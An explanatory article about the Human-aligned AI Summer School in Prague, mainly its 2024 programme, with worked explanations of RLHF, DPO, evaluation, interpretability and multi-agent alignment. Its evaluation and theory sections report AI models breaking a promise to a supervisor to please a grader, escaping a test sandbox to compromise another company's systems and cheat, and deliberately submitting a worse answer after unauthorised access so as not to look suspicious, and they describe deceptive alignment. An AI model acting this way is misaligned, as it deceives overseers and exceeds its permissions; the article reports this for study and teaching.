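# The Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague, July 2024

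## What was the 2024 school, and who organised, taught and attended it?

The Human-aligned AI Summer School is a short course on AI alignment in Prague. Its fourth edition ran from 17 to 20 July 2024, with lectures, workshops, panels and discussions for students and researchers. The organisers come from the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves or affects intend. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to get an overflowing inbox down to zero, and it deletes every message. The inbox is empty, but the owner wanted the messages dealt with, and people waiting for replies lose out too.

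"Human-aligned" in the school's name describes the AI, not the school. In 2018, one reader of an online summary that omitted the word "AI" thought the event was an experiment in sparing children the misery of school.

The organisers invited applications for the 2024 school in an announcement on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of alignment research, and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Most of the public detail about the school comes from that announcement, which describes a plan. There is also some later evidence that the school took place. At least one participant lists it on his website under July 2024, and the organisers counted the next edition as the fifth in *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025*.

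### Format

The organisers planned lectures (some in series on a single topic), expert panels, and workshops and discussions in smaller groups. They also left time for participants to meet, try out project ideas and talk informally. They intended the content to be mostly technical, on six themes that ranged from how large language models are trained to situations with many AI systems and many people.

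The school aimed to teach approaches and frameworks more than to present the latest results. A lecture on an approach has to explain what problem a line of work addresses, how its methods work and where they fail, whereas a speaker at a research conference usually has a short slot for one new finding and can expect the audience to know already why the problem matters.

The organisers said they would publish a detailed programme shortly before the event, so applicants had to decide without a timetable, using the previous school's programme as an illustration. An attendee's account of the first edition, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, gives a rough idea of how much lecturing to expect. The attendee tried to recall about 15 hours of talks and warned that the summary was incomplete.

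That account at first called the event a "camp", and one of the organisers replied to distinguish it from AI Safety Camp, a separate programme also due to meet in Prague that October, with many of the same organisers and participants. The organiser explained that the summer school followed the usual academic format of talks, coffee breaks and social events, and gave participants little time for their own research. AI Safety Camp gave participants a lot of time for independent research but had little structure, no talks by senior researchers and no university behind it. The organiser thought the two programmes might try mixing these formats one day, but wanted people to come to each with different expectations.

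The reply predates the 2024 school by six years, but the 2024 plan fits it well. The listed activities included project brainstorming, which is a small step towards the camp's way of working, though it only involves discussing possible projects. Four days of lectures, workshops and panels would leave little time to carry one out.

### The organisers

Charles University hosts ACS, and Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak lead it. When the group was new, it said it aimed to develop formal theories for neglected scenarios of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). It was then recruiting at almost every level, from master's students to postdoctoral researchers and research engineers, but most wanted a project manager with research experience. It was already fully funded. Its funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends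 grants to donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Gavenčiak is the named person most clearly linked to organising the 2024 school, as its announcement is among his posts on LessWrong. He describes himself there as a researcher in computer science theory and AI safety, and has also posted about InterLab, a toolkit for experiments in which several AI systems interact.

In one comment there, he considers how best to divide a $1,000 project budget between human labour and AI. In what he calls the human period, all of it should go to people. In the "cyborg period", the best division includes both, and would still include both if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, moving even the last dollar to a human makes the result worse, because the money buys less work or the human's input adds noise. He adds that people who give preferences and feedback to a well-aligned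 AI would remain a very valuable part of the system even then, though he is not sure whether this case belongs to the cyborg period or the AI period. He admits that the definitions are loose.

Kulveit's part in the 2024 school is less clear, because the records of his work for the school come from later editions. The organisers listed him as a speaker in 2025, affiliated with ACS and Charles University. In May 2026 he posted that year's announcement with Anna Gajdova, Gavenčiak and Vojta Kovarik. He may well have done similar work in 2024.

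### The speakers

The organisers published a first list of confirmed speakers with their invitation and said they would announce more. The list is good evidence of whom they had engaged by then, but weaker evidence of who taught, since speakers sometimes withdraw and others join late. Recordings are more reliable, and the organisers keep an archive of them from previous years. In *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026*, they referred applicants to this archive to see what calibre of speaker and range of topics to expect.

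On 21 July, the day after the school ended, a one-day workshop for alignment researchers took place in Vienna, just before the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), counted 129 participants, 11 invited speakers and 12 lightning talks. The invited speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic that spring.

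Researchers travelling to ICML in Vienna could have taught or studied at the school first, since Prague is about four hours away by train. This may have helped the organisers find speakers, but that is a guess based on the dates. Appearing at ICML is not evidence that someone lectured at the school.

Both events also covered interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally, and the evaluation of AI systems, which in Vienna meant tests for dangerous capabilities. The Vienna workshop held its invited talks and lightning talks in a single day, whereas the school had four days and could teach the same subjects more slowly.

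### Admission and participants

The organisers aimed the 2024 school at people who wanted to learn more about alignment, PhD students, researchers working on machine learning or AI outside academia, and talented students. Applicants did not need to be alignment researchers already, but the organisers assumed that everyone understood current machine-learning methods and some of the underlying theory.

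For an earlier edition they had spelled this out further. Privacy Salon's *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, an undated event listing, gives deep learning and reinforcement learning as examples of the methods a participant should understand. Deep learning trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its actions. The listing also recommends a basic grasp of the alignment problem and of three technical ideas:

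- specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its objective and defeats the purpose, like the assistant with the inbox
- instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with almost any other goal, such as acquiring resources
- interpretability.

The 2024 invitation did not repeat this list, but its general requirement had almost the same wording, so the list is a fair guide to the level at which the lecturers could start. Someone who had never trained a model would probably have struggled.

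The organisers assessed applications on a rolling basis, so early applicants had more places open to them than late ones. The advantage of applying early depends on how fast places fill, which seems to vary from year to year. The organisers expected most places for the July 2026 school to be gone by mid-June, but in 2025 they still had room in late June, asked readers to spread the word, and had extra money to support some participants.

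Leonard Bereska, who attended in 2024, was already teaching the subject. His website's page on teaching and talks, *academic*, lists the Prague school among the courses he took to learn more about AI and AI safety. The others include two machine-learning summer schools in 2022, in Milan and Helsinki, and an online AI safety course by the researcher Dan Hendrycks in August 2023.

At the University of Amsterdam, Bereska had assisted in courses on deep learning and supervised student projects on reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing the task. Between March 2023 and May 2024 he gave four talks on AI safety and interpretability, in Amsterdam, Singapore and Delft. He also co-taught the section on the safety of large language models in a master's course. His share was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out step by step how a trained network produces its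 output. One colleague prepared the material on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward learned from people's choices between answers, and another prepared the material on how a network's internal structure develops during training.

He had also co-founded the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam and helped organise its reading groups in early 2024. In July, he began supervising two students on the interpretability of networks built to withstand inputs designed to fool them.

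Bereska travelled to Prague for a school that covered RLHF and interpretability, which he and his colleagues were already lecturing on. He is one person, and people who keep a public list of their courses are likely to be further along in their careers than the average participant. Still, his case shows that the school could attract someone well past the beginner's stage. Such a participant may have come more for the themes he did not teach, or for the workshops and conversations, than for the introductory lectures.

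## What did the 2024 school set out to teach?

The announcement listed six themes, each with a title and at most a few sentences of description. It is a reliable guide to the subjects but does not record what any lecturer said about them.

The first theme was an overview of the alignment problem and current approaches to it. This would give participants from different fields a common starting point for the other five themes.

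### Large language models: RLHF and DPO

The second theme covered the methods developers use to align large language models, and the shortcomings of those methods. The organisers named RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), but did not limit the theme to them. Both belong to post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant with a chosen behaviour. Before post-training, a model continues whatever text it receives. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

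RLHF starts from human comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The gap between two scores should predict which answer people choose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

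The function σ turns any number into a probability. If both answers have the same score, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%.

Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term penalizes change. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. To compute it, one samples answers from the trained model, divides the probability that the trained model gives each answer by the probability that the starting model gave it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The number β sets the size of the penalty for each unit of divergence.

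The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on answers like the ones people compared. Its scores mean little for very different text, so without the penalty, training tends to produce odd answers that score highly but that nobody would choose.

DPO uses the same comparisons but needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the model itself: r equals β times the log-ratio of trained to starting probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given request. That term disappears when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the result into the formula for human choices gives a loss that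 developers can minimise directly:

loss = −log σ(β [log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer])

Suppose β is 0.1. Training has raised the preferred answer's log-ratio to 2, so the model is now about 7.4 times as likely to write it as at the start. The rejected answer's log-ratio has fallen to −1, which makes it a little over a third as likely as before. The log-ratios differ by 3, so the margin is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the loss is about 0.554, down from 0.693 before training, when both log-ratios were zero. With β at 0.5, the same change in the model would have reduced the loss to about 0.201. A small β therefore lets the model move a long way from its starting point before the loss flattens out.

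The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the preferred answer and −4 for the rejected one also give a margin of 0.3, even though the model has become less likely to write the preferred answer than it was at the start. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making preferred answers less likely, as long as the probability of rejected answers falls by a larger factor.

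Both methods also share a weakness, because the comparisons teach the model what raters approve of. Suppose someone asks whether a business plan is sound, and one answer points out a fatal flaw while another is warm and overlooks it. A hurried rater may well choose the second, and neither formula would correct the mistake. Shortcomings like this were a standard part of teaching on the subject by 2024. That June, a seminar at LaCoCo Lab, a university research group, had a session on the limitations of alignment, with readings on failures of safety training and open problems of RLHF.

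Since then, developers have greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning in which an automated grader scores the output, for instance by running tests on a program. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* lists one form of it, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, among the school's topics. A model can't flatter a test suite into giving it a higher score, but it can still learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task.

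Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 because a stray block of data in the prompt shows that a grader rewards even numbers.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that pursues good grades behaves the same as one that pursues the task itself whenever the grader rewards good work. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, to give them different beliefs about the grader. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and required it to promise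 a supervisor not to use that tool.

The researchers ran this test on an early and a late checkpoint (saved stages of training) of OpenAI's o3 model. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

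The invented documents might only have made certain ideas more prominent to the model, regardless of who was said to hold them. Two further results are evidence against this explanation. In coding tests that set other authorities against each other, such as users against developers, the gaps stayed small and changed little during training. The researchers also trained three models, each to please one known authority. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that the method identified the right authority for all three on short Python tasks. However, the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the model that OpenAI released.

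### Behavioural evaluation

The third theme was how to understand and oversee current AI systems by their behaviour. A behavioural evaluation tests a model by what it does on set tasks, without looking inside it.

A success in such a test is strong evidence that a model has a capability, because the model has just used it. A failure is weaker evidence that the capability is missing, since another prompt, better tools or more attempts might have produced a success. Yet safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often depend on failures. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises on which safety cases often rest. The first is that a model that does not show a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it, and the second is that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous capability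 appears.

Even a well-designed test can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a product that handles a million requests a day would have about 10,000 failures daily. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones.

Evaluators may test a model's aims or its abilities, and a model can be safe in one respect but dangerous in the other. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates tests for misalignment from tests for dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model could enable someone to accomplish. A model that helps a criminal break into a bank's network, for example, is dangerous because it does what its user wants.

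The guide describes an incident that involved both problems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from the isolated environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They had compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Their score would have been a poor measure of the skill being tested, and the escape was evidence of a much more worrying skill.

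A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues found a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified a conflict between the user's wishes and a grader's, treated it as a test, and wrote the code the user's way. The test may therefore overstate how well the model behaves. They also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. That score understates what the model could produce. These selected examples do not show how common either behaviour is.

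The organisers kept working on this theme. Gavenčiak's later posts include "Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness" and "If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?"

### Interpretability and the science of deep learning

The fourth theme was what goes on inside the models. One reason to look is that a system can give right answers for the wrong reasons. A network trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. That worked because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, and the network would have done well in a test on more images from the same hospitals. Testing it at a new hospital could expose the problem, but only if someone suspected that the hospital mattered. Examining what the network computes might reveal the problem even if no one did.

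Varma (2024), in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, explained why asking a model how it reached an answer, though the simplest method, is not enough. Developers train models to perform well without fully understanding how the models do it, and a model's own explanation is another output that needs checking.

Researchers have sometimes worked out the whole computation of a small network. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described such a case in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at the Vienna workshop. He had studied a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Its training rewarded only correct predictions. Nanda examined its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and found that it had learned a method based on trigonometry.

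The method, which the network learned by itself, treats each number as an angle. On a clock, nine is a turn of 270 degrees and five is a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, a full circle plus 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

Language models are far larger, and nobody has a complete account of this kind for any of them. Probes are a more modest tool. Researchers record a model's internal activity on examples they have already labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from that activity. They can then apply the classifier to new cases. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes". He called them simple and boring, but said they work. He wanted a range of methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe.

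Labels are a weak point, since nobody can label answers whose truth is unknown. Varma presented work on methods that try to find a model's knowledge without labels. He and his colleagues found that these methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the model's activity. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each prompt, a method could detect which word was added instead of whether the answer was true. Looking inside a model can therefore mislead much as looking at its behaviour can, and researchers need to check the results of each against the other.

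Developers already use internal monitoring in this way. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled. A model can be aware of a grader without writing about it, so someone reading its written reasoning could miss some of these cases.

### Alignment theory

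For the fifth theme, the organisers contrasted theory with "prosaic" alignment, such as RLHF, which works on systems built with current machine-learning methods. Theory aims at a deeper understanding that would also apply to other systems, including ones nobody has built yet.

The question of when training produces a system with an unintended goal shows the difference most clearly. In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. During training, this looked the same as pursuing the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it.

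The prosaic remedy is to put the coin in a different place each time. Many goals fit the same training, and a theorist would want to know which one a system will end up with and why.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave this question its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They considered trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, which can differ from the one used in training even if the system performs perfectly in training. In the case that worried them most, which they called deceptive alignment, the system understands that it is in training and that its objective might be changed. It then has a reason to behave as its developers want until that threat has passed.

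Moving the coin works because running right then stops earning reward. The same remedy may not work on a reward-seeking model, which aims at whatever the grader approves of. The grader's approval produces the reward, so if the model predicts the grader correctly, it scores well in every new training environment, and adding more environments gives training nothing to correct.

*Physics of RL*, which sets out a simplified mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In an invented example, a model trains in ten environments, each with its own useful habit that works nowhere else. Each habit starts with a weight of 100, and reward-seeking, which works everywhere, starts with a weight of 1. Every success doubles a strategy's weight. After one round through all ten environments, each habit has doubled once, to 200, while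 reward-seeking has doubled ten times, to 1,024. With only one environment, reward-seeking would never catch up, because it and the habit would double equally often.

The example assumes that what a model learns in one environment transfers fully to the others, which real training does not guarantee. *Physics of RL* presents a model with a similar trade-off, in which enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominant by the end even if it is very unlikely at the start.

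Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since tried to make such arguments quantitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They also tested it on real training runs. The line between theory and prosaic work is less clear than it looked in the 2024 announcement, because there are now measurements that bear on a question Hubinger and colleagues had to treat largely in the abstract.

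### Complex systems and multi-agent settings

The organisers introduced the last theme by asking what an AI should be aligned to. They argued that most realistic situations involve several people with a stake in the outcome and many interacting AI systems, so a solution to the alignment problem has to work in those situations too.

A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why aligning each system separately may not be enough. Ana and Ben both need a repair from the same busy workshop, and each has an AI assistant to arrange it. An assistant can book one appointment, or hold several in case its user's plans change. The points measure how well each user does.

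| | Ben's assistant books one | Ben's assistant holds several |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant books one** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 0, Ben 5 |
| **Ana's assistant holds several** | Ana 5, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

If Ben's assistant books one appointment, Ana gets 5 points if hers holds several and 3 if it books one. If Ben's assistant holds several, Ana gets 1 point if hers also holds several and 0 if it books one. Holding several is better for Ana in both cases, and the same is true for Ben. If each assistant faithfully serves its own user, both will therefore hold several appointments, and each user will get 1 point instead of the 3 they would have had if both assistants had booked one.

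Neither assistant has misunderstood its user. But alignment also takes in the people a system affects, and here serving one person well harms another.

One objection is that Ana may care about Ben, and a faithful assistant should take that into account. This helps only if she cares a lot. If she values each of Ben's points at more than two-thirds of one of her own, booking one appointment becomes the better choice whatever Ben's assistant does. Many people would not care that much about a stranger.

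Repeated dealings can also help. Suppose each assistant books one appointment as long as the other does, but holds several from then on if the other breaks the pattern. If the chance of another round is one half after each round, there will be two rounds on average. Keeping to the pattern earns 3 points a round, for an average total of 6. Breaking it at the start earns 5 points in the first round and an average of 1 point afterwards, which is also 6. If the chance of another round is any higher, keeping to the pattern earns more. Assistants that deal with thousands of strangers once each would not get this benefit.

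The workshop could also solve the problem without changing either assistant, by charging for extra appointments. If the fee were worth more than 2 points, a single booking would always be the better choice. Alignment among multiple agents can therefore depend on rules and institutions as well as on how developers train each model.

The table shows what assistants would do if they cared only about their own user's points. Language models, which have learned from human writing and post-training, may behave differently, so researchers need to test them. InterLab, the toolkit that Gavenčiak posted about, is meant for such experiments. In the booking example, researchers could let two models play many rounds, then vary whether the models can talk first or how strictly each model's instructions tie it to its own user.

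## How did the 2024 school differ from earlier and later ones?

The organisers planned six editions of the school between 2018 and 2026, all four-day events in Prague, but the subjects changed considerably. Blank cells in the table indicate missing information about an edition's themes or speakers.

| Year | Dates | Length | Themes | Named speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2–5 August | 4 days | Value learning; agent foundations; bounded rationality; side effects | 4 |
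| 2019 | 25–28 July | 4 days | Optimization and decision-making | |
| 2022 | 4–7 August | 4 days | | |
| 2024 | 17–20 July | 4 days | Overview of alignment; language models; behavioural evaluation; interpretability; theory; complex systems and multi-agent settings | |
| 2025 | 22–25 July | 4 days | Technical research; strategy and systemic alignment; foundational frameworks | 10 |
| 2026 | 13–16 July | 4 days | Arguments for AI risk; post-training; understanding AIs; representational alignment; complex systems | |

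The themes and speakers for 2018 come from an attendee's account written afterwards, which leaves out some talks. Those for the other years come from invitations and notices published before each event.

### 2018: working out what people want

Much of the teaching in 2018 was about how an AI system could learn what people want. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley (CHAI, 2018) reported that its researcher Daniel Filan spoke to about 30 students at the school and joined a panel. One of his subjects was inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the reward that best explains a person's behaviour.

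The attendee's account, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, describes two methods for inferring a person's rewards from their behavior. The Bayesian version updates the probability of each of many possible rewards as the person acts. This takes too much computing in practice because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each possible reward. The maximum-entropy version assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to e^(reward), so they usually, but not always, pick better options.

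Suppose Eva walks to work through the park on 80% of days and along the main road on 20%. The odds are 4 to 1, so the method gives the park a reward ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than the road's. With two options, this is the formula RLHF uses to turn people's choices between answers into scores. Someone who had followed the 2018 lectures would have recognised the mathematics of reward models in 2024.

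The result depends on what the method assumes about how people choose. Eva may take the park out of habit, and the method would still conclude that she prefers it. Filan also spoke about how people plan in stages. Someone who decides to fly to Vienna, and only then compares flights, may never notice that the train would have been better. A method that assumed this person had compared every complete journey would infer a dislike of trains.

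Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, another of his subjects, treats the person and the AI as players in a game in which both receive the person's reward. This gives the person a reason to teach. For example, a cook might work more slowly than she would if she only wanted to make dinner, so that the AI can follow each step.

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind lectured on side effects, the damage an AI system may do while pursuing its goal. One way to discourage them is to penalize the AI for any difference between the final state of the world and what would have happened if it had done nothing. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for catching a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the penalty for a difference is 4 points. If the robot puts the vase somewhere safe, it scores 6, because the vase would otherwise have broken. If it catches the vase and then smashes it,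 there is no difference to penalize, so it scores 10.

Relative reachability, the remedy Krakovna presented, penalises the robot only for making situations harder to reach than they would have been by default. Rescuing the vase brings no penalty, since the robot could still break it later. The robot therefore scores 10 for the rescue alone and gains nothing by smashing the vase. If the vase had been safe on a shelf, breaking it would have lost the robot points, because it could not repair the vase. Researchers still had to decide exactly how to calculate the default.

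Daniel Braun's talk on bounded rationality was also related to later methods. In the framework he presented, a decision-maker weighs the usefulness of a choice against the information it must process to move away from a starting point. The usual version measures this information with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which RLHF uses to keep a model close to its starting version.

Abram Demski gave two talks on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would think and act. The first was about probability and value, and several people were confused at the end and asked him what it meant. The second covered embedded agents, which have to reason about a world that contains them.

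The 2024 theory theme is the closest successor to these lectures. The attendee's account does not mention behavioural evaluation, interpretability or language models, though the missing talks may have touched on them. Their absence would not be surprising, since OpenAI had published its first GPT model only two months before the 2018 school.

### 2019 and 2022: a narrow focus, then a wider invitation

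The Alignment Newsletter's *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety* included a notice of the second school. That school focused on "optimization and decision-making", which is closer to the previous year's lectures on planning and bounded rationality than to the broader 2024 programme. Kulveit was the first-named author of the invitation, so he was working on the school at least five years before the 2024 edition.

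The next school came three years later. The pandemic probably explains the gap, as other Prague events had stopped too. In June 2022, *prg.ai newsletter #25*, from an organisation that promotes AI in Prague, reported that a summer school on multi-robot systems was back after a year off and a robot competition was back after two. The organisers also held no school in 2023 and do not seem to have published a reason, but they have planned one every year since.

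The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, awarded Gavenčiak $110,000 for the 2022 school. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the grant as support for a four-day event with 150 participants. That is about $733 per planned participant, though the school may have had other income. The school may have grown a great deal since 2018, but Filan's figure of about 30 could describe only the audience for his talks.

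The 2024 school was probably no longer than the previous one, in 2022. The grant record and the newsletter's dates both give four days for the 2022 school, so a blog notice that called it a three-day programme was probably mistaken.

In 2022 the organisers made a special effort to reach researchers outside computer science, encouraging people from fields such as evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics to bring their knowledge to alignment. The undated Privacy Salon listing, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, contains the same invitation, so it must describe the 2022 edition. The listing gives the venue as a Charles University address in Břehová Street.

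The organisers did not explain their choice of fields, but each has an obvious use:

- Evolutionary biologists study how selection for one thing, such as having descendants, produces animals that pursue other things, such as food and comfort. Training may likewise produce a system with goals its developers did not choose.
- Behavioural economists study how people's choices depart from what they want, which matters to anyone who trains a model on those choices.
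- Statistical physicists explain how large-scale behaviour, such as water freezing, arises from huge numbers of simple parts. A neural network also has a huge number of simple parts.

These newcomers still needed a grounding in machine learning, and they too were advised to know a few alignment concepts beforehand, such as specification gaming.

The 2024 invitation, *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* (2024), no longer included the appeal to other disciplines or the list of recommended concepts. Interpretability, which the organizers had previously advised participants to know about beforehand, became one of the six themes. The theme on complex systems and multi-agent settings kept some of the earlier interest in other disciplines, since biologists, economists and physicists all study systems with many interacting parts.

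The organisers also gave language models a theme of their own, with RLHF and DPO in its title. In the 2022 notices they promised only the latest trends in alignment research, so lecturers may have covered language models that year too. ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, came out in November 2022, three months after that year's school. By 2024, hundreds of millions of people had heard of it, which is probably why RLHF had such a prominent place.

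### 2025: strategy and gradual disempowerment

The 2025 organisers replaced the six themes with three broader areas. In the technical area, they kept behavioural evaluation and mechanistic interpretability, and added scalable oversight and model organisms. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. The organisers no longer named RLHF or DPO.

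The foundational frameworks area covered theories of agency, cooperation among multiple agents and realistic models of goal-directed behaviour. Much of this continued the theory and multi-agent themes of 2024, but bounded rationality, a subject from 2018, also returned.

The later school added strategy and systemic alignment as a topic, covering how soon powerful AI might arrive, how to govern it, the economics of its development, and gradual disempowerment. The organisers described "much" of that school's content as technical, whereas in 2024 they had written "mostly".

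The organizers named ten speakers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, was due to speak remotely. Noah Siegel worked at Google DeepMind, and Standa Fort had worked at both companies before joining a start-up. Lewis Hammond, from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the University of Oxford, had an obvious connection to the multi-agent material. The others were Fazl Barez (Oxford), Gavin Leech (Cambridge and Arb Research), Nathaniel Sauerberg (University of Texas at Austin), Torben Swoboda (KU Leuven and Vlerick Business School), Vojta Kovarik (Czech Technical University) and Kulveit.

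*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Kulveit wrote with several co-authors, came out six months before the 2025 school. It argues that people could lose their influence little by little, through ordinary incentives, without a hostile AI or any single great advance. Many other accounts of an AI catastrophe involve a system that seizes control suddenly.

Their argument begins with why institutions serve people. People vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also need them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. A strike by train drivers has force because it stops the trains, which it would no longer do if AI drove them.

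A company that keeps its staff when AI is cheaper may lose business to competitors that automate, so companies may automate even if their owners would prefer that nobody did. Changes in one part of society can also speed up changes in another. Automated companies can spend their profits on lobbying, governments can pass laws that favour automation, and AI-written media can make this seem normal. By the time people want to reverse the process, they may have too little influence left to do so.

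This argument extends the 2024 multi-agent theme from a few AI systems to a whole society. Society could end up worse off even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, much as two faithful assistants can leave both of their users worse off. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore proposed remedies beyond better training, including international coordination, comprehensive regulation and ways to strengthen people's influence.

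*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. AI development needs chip factories, electricity and investors, all of which depend on a fairly stable society. If automation caused mass unemployment and political turmoil, these might interrupt further AI progress.

The original argument contains a partial reply. If people can lose influence without any single transformative advance, delaying the most powerful systems would not remove the danger. A company that had already replaced its accountants would have little reason to rehire them if AI stopped improving. But if progress stopped while most work still needed people, they would keep their bargaining power. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much of the economy and government AI could run before progress was interrupted.

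### 2026: new forms of post-training and old arguments

Gajdova and three colleagues posted the 2026 invitation on 20 May, while the organisers were still confirming speakers. They again described the content as "mostly technical". Post-training, which had no place of its own among the three areas of 2025, was one of five topics, but the methods had changed since 2024. In place of RLHF and DPO, the organisers listed three others:

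- character training, which gives a model chosen values and traits of personality
- mid-training, an extra stage on selected data between the initial training on general text and post-training
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.

In a common version of the last method, the model attempts the same problem several times. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and gets two right. Each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer 0, so the average is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without anyone comparing the answers. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the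 model solves only some of the time.

An automatic check of this kind cannot show whether a reply to a grieving person was kind. Character training deals with qualities like kindness, and it can reuse the older methods. For example, a model can write several replies and judge which best fits a written list of traits, and developers can then train on those judgements much as they would train on human choices. The organisers' new list shows a change in what they highlighted, and does not mean that developers or the school had abandoned learning from preferences.

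The organisers also returned to the classical arguments for AI risk, and planned to examine how each had fared "against a decade of evidence". The arguments they named concerned sudden jumps in capability, trained systems that pursue objectives of their own, and scheming, in which an AI hides its aims while appearing to cooperate. The 2024 school had opened with an overview of the alignment problem. Sudden change returned to the programme after the attention to gradual change in 2025.

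Representational alignment, another of the 2026 topics, concerns whether capable AI systems come to organise the world in similar ways. One test uses 1,000 captioned pictures. A vision model processes the pictures and a language model processes the captions. For each picture, researchers find the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, then the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption. By chance, the two lists would have about 0.1 matching items on average, so an overlap of two or three would be strong evidence of a common structure. If AI systems also share that structure with people, researchers may find it easier to locate a concept such as honesty inside a model.

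After 2024, interpretability became part of a wider topic that also included the psychology of language models. Complex systems remained a topic, but the organisers now asked a larger question, "How do we align the post-AGI civilization?" In 2024, they had asked only what an AI should be aligned to when many people and systems are involved.

### What stayed the same

From 2022 to 2026, the organisers described the school's teaching aim in almost the same words. They also kept the same mix of formats and asked for the same technical background.

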